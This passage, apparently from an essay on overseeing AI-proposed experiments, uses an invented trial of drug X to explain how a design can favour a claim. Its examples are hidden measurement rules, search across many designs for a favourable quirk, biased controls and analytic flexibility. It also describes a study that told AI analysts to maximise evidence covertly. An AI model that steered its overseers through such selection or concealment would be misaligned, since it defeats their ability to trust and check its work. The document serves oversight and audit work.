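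A similar check is possible for X. Suppose twenty hospitals share the 4,500 patients equally. If X works exactly as claimed, each hospital has about a 75% chance of recording fewer complications on X than on placebo, so all twenty would do so less than 1% of the time. If all twenty did, that would suggest either that X is better than the AI thought or that a rule is keeping most of the complications in the X group off the record. However, this check would miss a fever rule that lowered the recorded rate by just the amount the AI had predicted.

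### Would the trial have exposed a false claim?

Overseers who can't agree on a starting probability can still ask whether the trial would have caught the error if X were useless. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes this the central requirement for evidence in *Severe Testing* (2025), where she argues that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. A fair version of the stricter trial meets this requirement well, since it has a 99% chance of not favouring a useless drug. The fever rule, which can make a useless drug look as good as a working one, lowers that chance to about 10%, even though the published result could look the same.

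One of Mayo's criticisms of Bayes factors is that they compare two hypotheses, which may not cover all the possibilities. In Mayo's example, a white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it overwhelmingly supports, by comparison, the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. But it hardly shows that the proportion is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, the factor of 90 compares "X works" with "X does nothing and the trial is fair", and leaves out "X does nothing and the trial is unfair".

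Mayo also objects that a Bayes factor ignores how researchers arrived at the hypothesis or the test, so a hypothesis tailored to the data can score as well as one stated in advance. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whom Mayo is answering, accept that the factor depends only on how probable the data are under the two hypotheses, but they think a Bayesian can account for the severity of a test in another way.

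Including f answers much of this criticism, because it puts the unfair trial back into the comparison and accounts for how the proposer chose the design. But f is still a judgement, and two people who assign it different values will draw different conclusions from the same result. Mayo's question at least gives them a reason to check the protocol for the feature that would have exposed a useless drug. Mayo says in a note that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough to make a test severe, so the AI's good faith would not be enough either.

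### Bias in plain sight

A design can favour one side without hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, but the judge knows exactly how it works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

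The judge would acquit everybody without an investigation, and would convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

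The judge reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make the verdicts any more accurate. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60, half of them wrongly, and correctly acquits 40. That makes 70 correct verdicts, as many as acquitting everybody would. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at a threshold, and the investigation produces just enough evidence to reach that threshold as often as possible.

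If hospitals would adopt X once it was 50% likely to work, a proposer that wanted only adoption could aim for the same effect. Its best design would give a positive result for every drug that works and for about 5.3% of useless ones. In a thousand cases like this one, hospitals would adopt 50 working drugs and 50 useless ones. The trial in the original plan, with its 5% false-positive rate, is close to this design. But 5% is also the usual convention, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the AI was trying to manipulate anyone.

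Raising the threshold protects the overseers as long as they understand the design. If they required 95% certainty, they would adopt at most about 53 drugs in a thousand cases, and 50 of those would work. A hidden flaw removes this protection, because the overseers would believe that the false-positive rate was 1% when it was much higher, and would wrongly conclude that they had reached their threshold.

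### Choosing one design out of many

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor knows no more about the defendant than the judge does. A proposer that knows more about drugs and hospitals than its overseers has a further advantage, because it can search many sound-looking designs for one that will favour its claim.

Suppose the AI drafts ten designs for the trial of X, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a quirk that would favour the claim even if it were false. The fever rule could be such a quirk. If the AI picked a design at random, f would be 5%. If it could recognise the quirks and picked a design with one whenever it could, f would be 40%, the chance that at least one of the ten has a quirk (1 − 0.95^10). A positive result would then raise the probability of the claim only from 5% to about 11%. The AI would not have written any flaw on purpose, and reviewers who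 compared its design with ordinary practice might find nothing unusual.

An AI could make this selection honestly. If it believes in X, it may prefer the design that it expects to give the clearest positive result. Some designs will promise a clear result because they measure the complication accurately and others because of a quirk, so this preference could lead it to choose either kind. The ten designs may also share their quirks, for instance if they all rely on the same ward practice, in which case searching through them would find a flaw less than 40% of the time.

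Asking why the AI rejected other designs can be as informative as inspecting the one it chose. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) examines how evidence for a claim can make the claim less probable when someone could easily have produced stronger evidence. Psychologists have found that people sometimes become less convinced of a hypothesis after seeing weak evidence for it. They have usually treated this as an error, but the paper shows that it can be good Bayesian reasoning. If testing every patient for a complication would cost little more than testing only those with a fever, an AI that chooses the weaker test without giving a good reason has provided some evidence against its own claim.

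### How well AI predicts experimental results

A proposer can exploit this kind of selection only as far as it can predict each design's result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025), Wen, Si and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1, after training on 6,000 earlier pairs of AI research ideas, could predict which idea in a pair would work better. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while models without this training did no better than guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, a system built on the trained model scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. Small models can also learn to do this. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% on a similar task after training.

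Models did worse in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (April 2026), fifteen models correctly predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental outcomes, about the same as human experts. The experts could tell which of their predictions were reliable, but the models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A proposer with that weakness could not rely on its own choice of design. But the newest of these models came out around the end of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what a proposer could do now.

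Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same project. They measured errors against the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, and random variation kept the average error from falling below about 0.211. The best models closed about half of that gap, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

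The laboratory benchmark of Tu and colleagues (November 2026) is the closest to the drug trial. In a typical run, an agent put 64% of pairs of experimental conditions in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Giving one model almost five times as long to work did not improve its predictions. Accuracy depended far more on the task. All thirteen set-ups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 out of 1 when ranking ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking eight such electrolytes by the range of voltages they withstand. The AI in the drug example might likewise predict one outcome measure very well and another not at all, and the overseers might not know which.

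For a rough calculation, suppose that the AI can rank the ten designs by their tendency to mislead as well as the best agent ranked laboratory conditions. Suppose also that this tendency follows a bell curve and that the worst 5% of designs would produce a false positive. If the AI wanted a misleading design, it would get one about one time in six, compared with one in twenty if it guessed and two in five if it predicted perfectly. A positive result would then raise the probability that the claim is true from 5% to about 22%. If the AI searched a hundred designs instead of ten, it would succeed about one time in three. An AI that can draft designs easily can therefore make up for mediocre predictions by drafting more of them.

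None of these benchmarks tested whether a model can find a design that would mislead people, and doing so may be easier or harder than predicting results in general. Tu and colleagues also left out comparisons with an obvious trend, so a proposer might do better on ordinary choices than their scores suggest. Asking another AI to predict the trial's result is a weak check on the proposer, because Tu and colleagues found that the agents' rankings agreed more closely with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33).

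### What to write down before the trial

The overseers can start by making a table of what the hypothesis and each rival explanation predict. The entries below are from the invented example.

| If this is true | Complications recorded under the fever rule | Number of tests that doctors order | Complications found by testing every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X prevents the complication | 7% on X, 10% on placebo | Fewer on X, because fewer patients fall ill | Fewer on X |
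| X does nothing and the trial is fair | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| X lowers fever, so doctors test fewer patients | 7% on X, 10% on placebo | Fewer on X | Equal |
| Doctors guess who is on X and diagnose the complication less readily | Fewer on X | Equal or fewer on X | Equal, if whoever reads the tests doesn't know who took X |

The proposer's trial measures only the complications recorded under the fever rule, and the hypothesis and the fever explanation predict the same result on that measure. Counting the tests wouldn't distinguish between them either, but testing every patient would. The overseers should either add that testing to the plan or accept that a positive result won't rule out the fever explanation.

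Someone other than the proposer should fill in the table first, and the proposer can then add rivals and correct the predictions. The table should give the size of each predicted effect as well as its direction, because a fall from 10% to 2% would be a poor fit for a claim that predicts a fall from 10% to 7%. Some evidence suggests that models can work this way. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 spend longer thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with the results that would make it abandon an experiment. The table can include only the rivals someone has thought of, so f has to cover the rest.

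The overseers should also ask the AI for every design it considered and rejected, why it rejected each one, and what result it expected from each if X worked and if X did nothing. If the AI keeps logs of its work, they can check the list against them. If the list includes a stronger design that was also easy to run, the AI should have a convincing reason for rejecting it. If several designs are acceptable, the overseers can pick one at random. In the example with ten designs, that would lower the chance of a misleading one from 40% back to 5%. Picking at random wouldn't help if the AI had already filled the list with designs that shared the same quirk.

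Finally, each overseer should write down an estimate of f, with reasons, before seeing any data or consulting the others. They may go below the 10% starting value if they have removed a flaw and checked that nothing similar remains, or above it if the AI searched hundreds of designs and won't explain its choice. They can then use the formula to work out what a positive result would mean under each estimate, and agree what they will do in each case.

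The estimates have to be written down before the trial because a surprising result makes it tempting to change them. A specialist who opposes X could explain away any success by raising f to 50%, and an enthusiast could lower it to 1%. If the estimates are already on file, anyone who wants to change theirs after the trial has to name something they have learned about the design since.

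## Checking what is compared with what

The most direct way to lower f is to find and remove flaws in the plan. The trial's result is a difference between two groups, so the overseers should start by checking whether the groups differ in anything besides X. They can do this by tracing the patients' path through the planned trial, from the choice of hospitals to the day the trial stops.

### Who takes part

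Suppose X helps only people with a certain gene variant, and lowers their complication rate from 10% to 4%. If half the patients in the hospitals that the AI chooses carry the variant, a well-run trial there will show a fall from 10% to 7%, just as the AI predicted. But if only a tenth of patients nationally carry it, the national rate will fall to 9.4%. Over 100,000 operations a year, that would mean 600 fewer complications, rather than the 3,000 expected from the trial result. Randomisation can't reveal this, because it only divides the patients already in the trial.

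Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, describes a dispute of this kind. In 1996, an analysis with no company funding concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters don't believe it works for such patients. The Pfizer-backed researchers complained that the earlier work used inadequate doses of the antidepressants.

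To prevent such a dispute over X, the overseers can ask the AI which patients it expects X to help, and by how much, before anyone discusses hospitals. Someone else can then pick hospitals at random from all those that treat such patients. If the AI has a good reason to prefer certain hospitals, such as better records, it should also predict what the trial would find in the others.

### How patients come to receive X

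Suppose the AI suggests a cheaper alternative to its placebo trial. Hospitals already stock X, so each ward could start using it when ready, and researchers could compare the wards that adopt X first with those that haven't yet. But wards with time to try something new may be the ones with healthier patients. Say 20% of patients on the early wards are severe cases, compared with 40% on the others. Suppose also that the complication affects 10% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, and that X has no effect.

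Among 100 patients on the early wards, the 80 mild cases have 8 complications and the 20 severe cases have 6, for a total of 14. Among 100 patients on the other wards, the 60 mild cases have 6 complications and the 40 severe cases have 12, for a total of 18. X therefore appears to prevent more than a fifth of complications.

| Patients per group | Complications on X wards and other wards | Apparent benefit, in percentage points (95% interval) | Chance of a gap this large from luck alone |
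|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70 and 90 | 4 (−0.5 to 8.5) | 8% |
| 1,050 | 147 and 189 | 4 (0.9 to 7.1) | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 700 and 900 | 4 (2.6 to 5.4) | Less than one in ten million |

A careful reader would call the result inconclusive with 500 patients per group but overwhelming with 5,000, when the confidence interval would exclude the true effect of X, which is zero. The extra patients give a more precise estimate of the difference between the wards, and that difference has nothing to do with X.

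Comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild would remove the false benefit if the records were accurate, because the rate is 30% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones on both groups of wards. But suppose the records put one patient in four in the wrong category. Among patients recorded as severe, the rate would be 18.6% on the X wards and 23.3% on the others. Among those recorded as mild, it would be 11.5% and 13.6%. The adjustment would remove only about a fifth of the false benefit, yet the AI could truthfully say that the analysis had adjusted for severity. The overseers should therefore ask how patients come to be on one treatment rather than the other. If that depends on anyone's judgement, or on a ward's readiness, they should assume that the groups differ in ways nobody has recorded.

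Randomising the patients solves this problem, because it spreads severe cases across both groups even if the records are inaccurate. Randomising whole wards may not solve it, because the balance then depends more on the number of wards than on the number of patients. Suppose two wards have milder patients and two have sicker ones. One of the six ways to choose two wards for X gives it both of the milder wards, which recreates the confound in full. With ten wards of each kind, the chance of that falls from one in six to one in 184,756, although smaller imbalances would still be common.

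Randomisation can also fail if the staff who enrol patients find out what the next patient will receive. A doctor who believes in X could keep a frail patient waiting until the next assignment is a placebo. Preventing this requires allocation concealment, which means hiding each assignment until the patient is in the trial. *Allocation concealment in randomised trials* (Schulz and Grimes, 2002) argues that a random sequence should make little difference without it. *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* (Schulz, 1995) collects anonymous accounts of how people worked out upcoming assignments, with methods as simple as shining a light through an envelope.

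*Allocation concealment and blinding* recommends methods such as opaque numbered envelopes, identical coded containers and central assignment by telephone or web. It also warns that staff may guess assignments that follow a known pattern. For example, if X visibly lowers fever and every block of four patients contains two on X and two on placebo, a nurse who has guessed the first three assignments can work out the fourth. A remote computer that varies the block size would make guessing much harder, though no method is completely tamper-proof.

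The measured effect of poor randomisation is fairly small. *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials* (Savovic, Turner and colleagues, 2015) analysed 2,815 trials and found that those with poor or unclear randomisation reported odds ratios about 9% more favourable to the treatment. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of this type. Poor or unclear allocation concealment was associated with significantly larger effects in 11 of 18 analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, and in 5 of the 6 analyses of subjective outcomes. But *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average (a ratio of 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 1.04).

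If X did nothing and the true complication rate was 10%, a 9% bias in the odds would lower the recorded rate on X to about 9.2%. The AI predicts 7%, so an average lapse in randomisation couldn't explain a result that large. But the 9% figure is an average that includes many trials in which nobody tampered with anything and the report was merely vague. Where staff exploit a gap in concealment, the bias could be much larger.

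### What the comparison group receives

The designer also decides what the comparison group gets. Drug companies often design trials of their own products, which is the best-documented human parallel to an AI testing its own claim.

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two doctors read 30 of the sponsored abstracts, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged which drug came out ahead. In 27 of them, the drug they picked was the sponsor's. Trials of the same two drugs could favor different ones depending on which company sponsored the trial.

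Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor, and the doses were among the clearest. By the mid-1990s, studies had shown that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working better. The manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used more; several allowed up to 12 mg, and one left out the 4 mg dose. Some trials gave too little olanzapine, capping it at 15 mg although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

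A short trial may also end before risperidone has had its full effect, because doctors have to raise its dose in steps but can start olanzapine at full strength. Risperidone went on sale more than five years before some of its rivals, so a trial could include patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. The reports seldom included this information.

A company could defend most of these choices, just as the AI could defend the fever rule. Many of the dose ranges, for example, followed the manufacturer's package insert. Standard quality checks don't catch the problem. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they were no worse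 on randomisation, concealment or follow-up, and were better at blinding. The review concluded that the usual tools for assessing bias can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is what the product was compared with. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug.

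Heres and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the causes is speculative, because only repeating a trial without the suspect feature would show whether that feature mattered. They think most of the biases were subtle and unintentional, and they point out that company trials often used better methods than independent ones. The nine trials in their collection that received no company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group.

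### Whether sponsors simply pick winners

Companies can reasonably reply that they know their drugs well and pay for the trials they expect to win, so favourable results may reflect good judgement. An AI could make the same argument about X.

The contradictory results in the antipsychotic trials show that this can't be the whole explanation, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. Suppose the sponsor had the better drug in half of the 30 trials, and all of those trials favoured it. To reach 90% overall, the sponsor must also have won 80% of the other half. This shows how often a sponsor can get a favourable result without having the better drug, but it isn't an estimate of f for the trial of X, since companies can also choose which trials to publish and how to word the abstracts.

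Oostrom tested the reply by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders, in a sample that included 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker had a stake in the trial. Companies did choose better drugs to test, as the reply suggests, and they also chose weaker drugs to test them against. Neither choice can explain the 49%, because that figure comes from comparing trials of the same pair of drugs.

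Most of the 49% may come from selective publication rather than design. Oostrom estimated that including unpublished trials would remove between about half and 90% of the effect, depending on how many there were. Differences in design, such as dose, length and the patients' age and severity of illness, explained only about 4% of the effect. But the 95% interval ran from −38% to 45%, so design could account for nearly half of the effect or none of it. The data also lacked many features that might matter, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

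Oostrom found no significant difference in dose between sponsored and other trials of the same drugs, which seems to conflict with the risperidone example. Both findings could be right, because about three quarters of Oostrom's data came from antidepressant trials, while Heres and colleagues looked only at antipsychotics.

This evidence is partly reassuring about the trial of X. A hospital system that announces a single trial can't easily hide the result, so the bias that Oostrom considers most important would mostly disappear. The choice of comparison could still bias the result, and the 49% doesn't measure how much companies gain from choosing a weak comparison treatment.

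Heres and colleagues suggest letting the competitor set the dose and schedule of its own drug, because it knows that drug best. For the trial of X, the AI could set the dose of X, and the sceptical specialists could decide what the other group receives. They should ask what these patients would get without a trial. If most of them would get another drug, Y, that already prevents some of the complications, then a comparison with placebo would show only that X is better than nothing, when hospitals would need to know whether it is better than Y.

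Letting opponents choose the comparison has limits. The specialists can make sure the comparison group gets good care, but they can't correct for a property of X that they don't know about. They could also unfairly favor that group, such as by giving it far more nursing than any ordinary ward could provide. The AI should therefore be allowed to object in writing, and someone outside the dispute should settle it.

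### Who leaves and when the trial stops

Excluding certain patients before randomisation limits the people to whom the result applies but leaves the two groups comparable, whereas excluding them afterwards can create a difference between the groups. Suppose X has no effect on the complication, so that 105 of the 1,050 patients on X develop it. X also causes nausea, and 140 of the frailest patients stop taking it, 42 of whom develop the complication. If the plan counts only patients who finish their tablets, 63 of the remaining 910 patients on X have the complication, or 6.9%. The rate on placebo is still 10%, so the trial appears to confirm the AI's prediction almost exactly.

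A rule that drops patients who stop taking a drug can look reasonable, since patients who don't take the drug can't show whether it works. Some of the antipsychotic trials used a similar rule. They kept only the patients who had responded to treatment by the end of a first phase of up to eight weeks, then measured how well those patients did over the following months.

The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the tablets. In the example, this would put the 42 complications back and return the rate to 10%. It can't help with patients whom nobody can trace, so the overseers should ask how many patients the trial is likely to lose from each group and why. If the trial loses more patients from one group, they can recalculate the result assuming that the missing patients did badly.

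The choice of stopping date can also favour the hypothesis. Oostrom mentions interviews in which trial managers named early stopping as one way a conflict of interest can affect a trial. Suppose researchers look at the data five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as the result passes the usual 5% test. If X does nothing, they still have about a 14% chance of a positive result. The Bayes factor of a positive result then can't exceed 7, compared with 16 for a single look at the end. Such a result could raise the probability of the claim from 5% to at most about 27%.

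The overseers can fix the number of patients in advance, or allow early looks at the results but demand much stronger evidence at each one. A committee that doesn't include the proposer should decide whether to stop the trial early. Even under a strict rule, a trial that stops early for success will tend to exaggerate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. The overseers should also check the length of follow-up. If X merely delays the complication from the third week to the sixth, a trial that counts complications for 30 days will make X appear to prevent it. Following the patients for 90 days would reveal the delay.

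### Comparisons with a known answer

Most of these checks depend on someone thinking of the right difference to look for. Another approach is to make a comparison in which X can't have an effect and see whether the groups differ anyway. Laboratory scientists have long done this by running an experiment without the active ingredient. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) proposed the method for studies of human populations in *Negative Controls*.

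According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the treatment must not affect a negative control, and the suspected bias must affect the control in much the same way as it affects the real outcome. In the ward comparison, blood transfusions during surgery would qualify if patients didn't take X until the next day. Suppose 4% of mild cases and 12% of severe cases need a transfusion. The rate would be 5.6% on the early wards and 7.2% on the others. With 5,000 patients per group, luck would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. X can't have prevented transfusions that took place before anyone took it, so the two groups of patients must have differed from the start.

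Last year's records would be an even simpler control. If the mix of patients on each ward hasn't changed, the early wards already had a complication rate of 14%, and the others 18%, before any of them used X, so the records would show the whole supposed benefit without X.

A similar check exposed a real confound in research on flu vaccines. Many studies had found that older people who got the vaccine were much less likely to die or be hospitalized during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) examined 72,527 people aged 65 or over, and also looked at periods outside the flu season, when the vaccine should make little difference. The vaccinated people were already less likely to die before the season began. Healthier people had been more likely to get the vaccine, just as patients with milder illness in the invented example were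 more likely to get X.

*Negative Control Outcomes* (Arnold and Ercumen, 2016) proposes using negative controls in randomised trials too. But each one detects only the biases that it shares with the real outcome. In the AI's original placebo trial, transfusion rates would be about equal in the two groups because patients were assigned at random, so comparing those rates would reveal nothing about the fever rule. To detect the rule's effect, the overseers would need an outcome that X is known not to prevent and that doctors also look for only when a patient has a fever, such as a bladder infection. If the trial recorded fewer bladder infections among patients on X, the likely reason would be that doctors were testing fewer of them.

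An AI that wanted to reassure its overseers could choose a control that doesn't share the bias of the main comparison. Overseers might not notice, since researchers seldom justify their choice of control even in ordinary studies. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias. It is therefore safer for the overseers to choose the controls, and the AI may add others as long as it explains what bias each one would detect.

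A control that shows no difference is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 500 patients per group, transfusions would number 28 in one group and 36 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. *Negative controls* adds that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out, and that a control may show a difference because of a bias that doesn't affect the main result. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as no difference. For the trial of X, the overseers could calculate how large a gap in the control would be enough to explain the predicted benefit, then require a result precise enough to rule out a gap that large.

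A positive control, by contrast, is a comparison with a known effect that the experiment has to detect. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide to research with health records, describes both kinds of control as questions whose answers researchers already know. Positive controls matter most when the hypothesis is that two treatments are equally good, because a careless trial will favour that hypothesis. If patients on both drugs often forget their tablets, a good drug and a useless one will look much the same.

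Suppose the AI claimed that X was no worse than drug Y, and earlier trials had firmly established that Y lowers the complication rate from 10% to 6%. The trial should include a placebo group, because if Y didn't do better than placebo, the trial couldn't show that X was as good as Y. The overseers would also have to check what the plan means by "no worse". Heres and colleagues found trials that accepted a drug as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of its competitor's effect. By that standard, X could pass while preventing only 2.4 complications per 100 patients instead of 4. At that rate, replacing Y with X in 100,000 operations a year would lead to 1,600 more complications each year.

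A positive control can also reveal exaggeration, if earlier research has established the size of its effect. Drug Y would easily pass a test of whether it works at all on the early wards, because their milder patients would make any drug look good. But Y should reduce complications by 40%, which on the early wards would lower the rate from 14% to 8.4%. Compared with the 18% on the other wards, that would look like a 53% reduction. The overseers would then know that the comparison exaggerated Y's effect, and would have good reason to think it exaggerated X's as well.

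## Checking the measurements and fixing the analysis in advance

Even if the two groups differ only in X, someone still has to decide what to count in each group and how to draw a conclusion from the counts. The fever rule is a flaw in the counting. Checking the measurements comes first, because no analysis can repair a record that is missing a third of the complications in one group.

### When the drug changes the measure

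Waiting for complications is slow, so the AI may propose a quicker measurement. Suppose patients who develop the complication usually have a high level of a certain protein in their blood beforehand. Among patients not taking X, 20% have a raised level. The complication develops in 40% of those patients and in 2.5% of the rest. A trial that measured the protein would need about 310 patients instead of 2,100 if it aimed to detect a fall from 20% to 10% in the share with a raised level. If X produced that fall, the overseers might expect the complication rate to drop from 10% to about 6%.

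That expectation is reasonable only if X lowers the protein by preventing the illness. If X just stops the liver from making the protein, the blood tests improve but the patients are as ill as before, and 10% of them still develop the complication.

Cardiologists made a mistake like this in the 1980s. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors hoped that this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patients had at least six extra beats an hour and had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed,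 about three quarters of those recruited. By the measure cardiologists had been using, the treatment had already worked for everyone who was randomised.

The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989 because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. A follow-up trial continued with a third drug, ethmozine, but it also ended early because of excess deaths, even though the drug suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

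The extra beats did predict death. But flecainide slows the heart's electrical signals, and Karakasis and colleagues explain that in heart muscle short of blood, this can set off a more dangerous rhythm than the one the drug suppresses. They also argue that doctors have since applied the result too widely. Most of the trial's patients had had a heart attack within the previous month, and some later observational studies found no excess deaths among carefully selected patients with stable heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues don't consider those studies strong enough to change practice. Still, a stand-in measure can mislead for one drug in one kind of patient and work acceptably elsewhere, so its past successes don't show whether it will work for X.

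The overseers could tell whether X only hides the protein by checking how often patients with a normal level develop the complication. If X does only hide it, some patients on X will have a normal level and still develop the complication, so the rate among patients with a normal level will be 6.7% instead of 2.5%. But this check requires testing patients for the complication, so the trial may as well count complications from the start.

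### Testing a measure on known cases

The complication also has to be measured before it is recorded in the database, and the overseers can test the measuring procedure before the trial. They first examine every patient in a group thoroughly to establish who has the complication. They then apply the proposed procedure to the same patients and count the cases it misses.

Some of these patients must be taking X, because the dangerous errors are those that differ between the groups. If X had no effect, the true complication rate might be 10% in both groups. A rule that missed 30% of complications in both groups would then record 7% in each, correctly showing no difference. A rule that missed 30% only among patients on X would record 7% for them and 10% for the other group, which is exactly what the AI predicted.

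X is cheap and familiar, so some surgical patients already take it for other reasons. If the overseers tested 100 of these patients for complications, whether or not they had a fever, they would find about ten. A fever rule that misses 30% of cases would have less than a 3% chance of catching all ten. With 300 patients and 30 complications, that chance would be about 1 in 40,000. If the rule caught all 30, the overseers could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of cases. This check would take a few weeks and would expose a flaw that the 2,100-patient trial would not reveal.

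The same approach works for people who make diagnoses. A radiologist could read fifty scans with notes saying the patients took X, then read the same scans some weeks later with notes saying the patients took a placebo. If the diagnoses change with the notes, the trial needs to hide the treatment from whoever reads its scans. The overseers should choose the test cases themselves, since an AI could pick cases so obvious that any rule would catch them.

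### How an analysis can drift towards a result

Even with a sound measure, there are several defensible ways to process and test the data from the trial's 2,100 patients. The freedom to choose among them is called analytic flexibility. In the invented results below, X has no effect but looks slightly effective by chance.

| Patients and complications counted | On X | On placebo | Chance of a gap this large from luck alone |
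|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 98 of 1,050 (9.3%) | 115 of 1,050 (11.0%) | 22% |
| Leaving out emergency operations | 78 of 900 (8.7%) | 97 of 900 (10.8%) | 13% |
| Also leaving out complications on the first day | 65 of 900 (7.2%) | 89 of 900 (9.9%) | 4% |

Both exclusions are defensible, because emergency patients often miss their first dose and X can't prevent a complication that began before the drug had time to act. An analyst who was disappointed by the first row and went looking for reasons might adopt both exclusions in good faith. The result in the last row passes the usual 5% test and almost matches the AI's prediction.

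Besides exclusions, the analyst chooses covariates, the patient characteristics, such as age and severity, that the analysis adjusts for. If the outcome is a number, such as a protein level, the analyst may transform it by taking its logarithm or by dividing patients into high and low groups. The analyst may also model each hospital separately or pool them all. Someone also decides when to stop collecting data. With three reasonable options for each of these five choices, there are 243 possible analyses of the table of patients.

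Trying analyses until one gives a significant result is known as p-hacking. *p-hacking-skills*, a software tool for auditing such searches, includes simulations of how each analysis choice affects the false positive rate when the true effect is zero. An analyst who makes no flexible choices gets a false positive 5% of the time. Flexibility in choosing covariates raises that rate to 7%, in excluding outliers to 13%, in deciding when to stop collecting data to 19%, and in transforming variables to 25%. Using several such strategies one after another raises it to 51%. At that rate, the Bayes factor of a positive result can't be much above 2, so the result would raise the probability of the claim about X from 5% to no more than about 9%. A trial that counts a yes-or-no event offers fewer transformations than the simulated data did, so its false positive rate would probably be lower.

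Analysts can reach different answers from the same data even when they aren't hunting for a particular result. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Each team could defend its answer, and someone who read only one report would not have known that the others existed.

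### What AI analysts do with the same freedom

Assembling 29 human teams takes months. AI models can produce thousands of analyses in far less time, and Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models this way in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The researchers reused the football records and added two datasets. One came from a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, with the hypothesis that the help makes them slower. The other came from American election surveys, with a hypothesis about whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. Each model received the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided everything else.

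Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told the model to treat the hypothesis as probably false in one version and probably true in another. In the most extreme version, they told it to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by whatever means and not to disclose that it had done so. An AI auditor then checked the full records of all 4,946 runs for invented results, wrong quantities and invalid methods, and passed 3,303.

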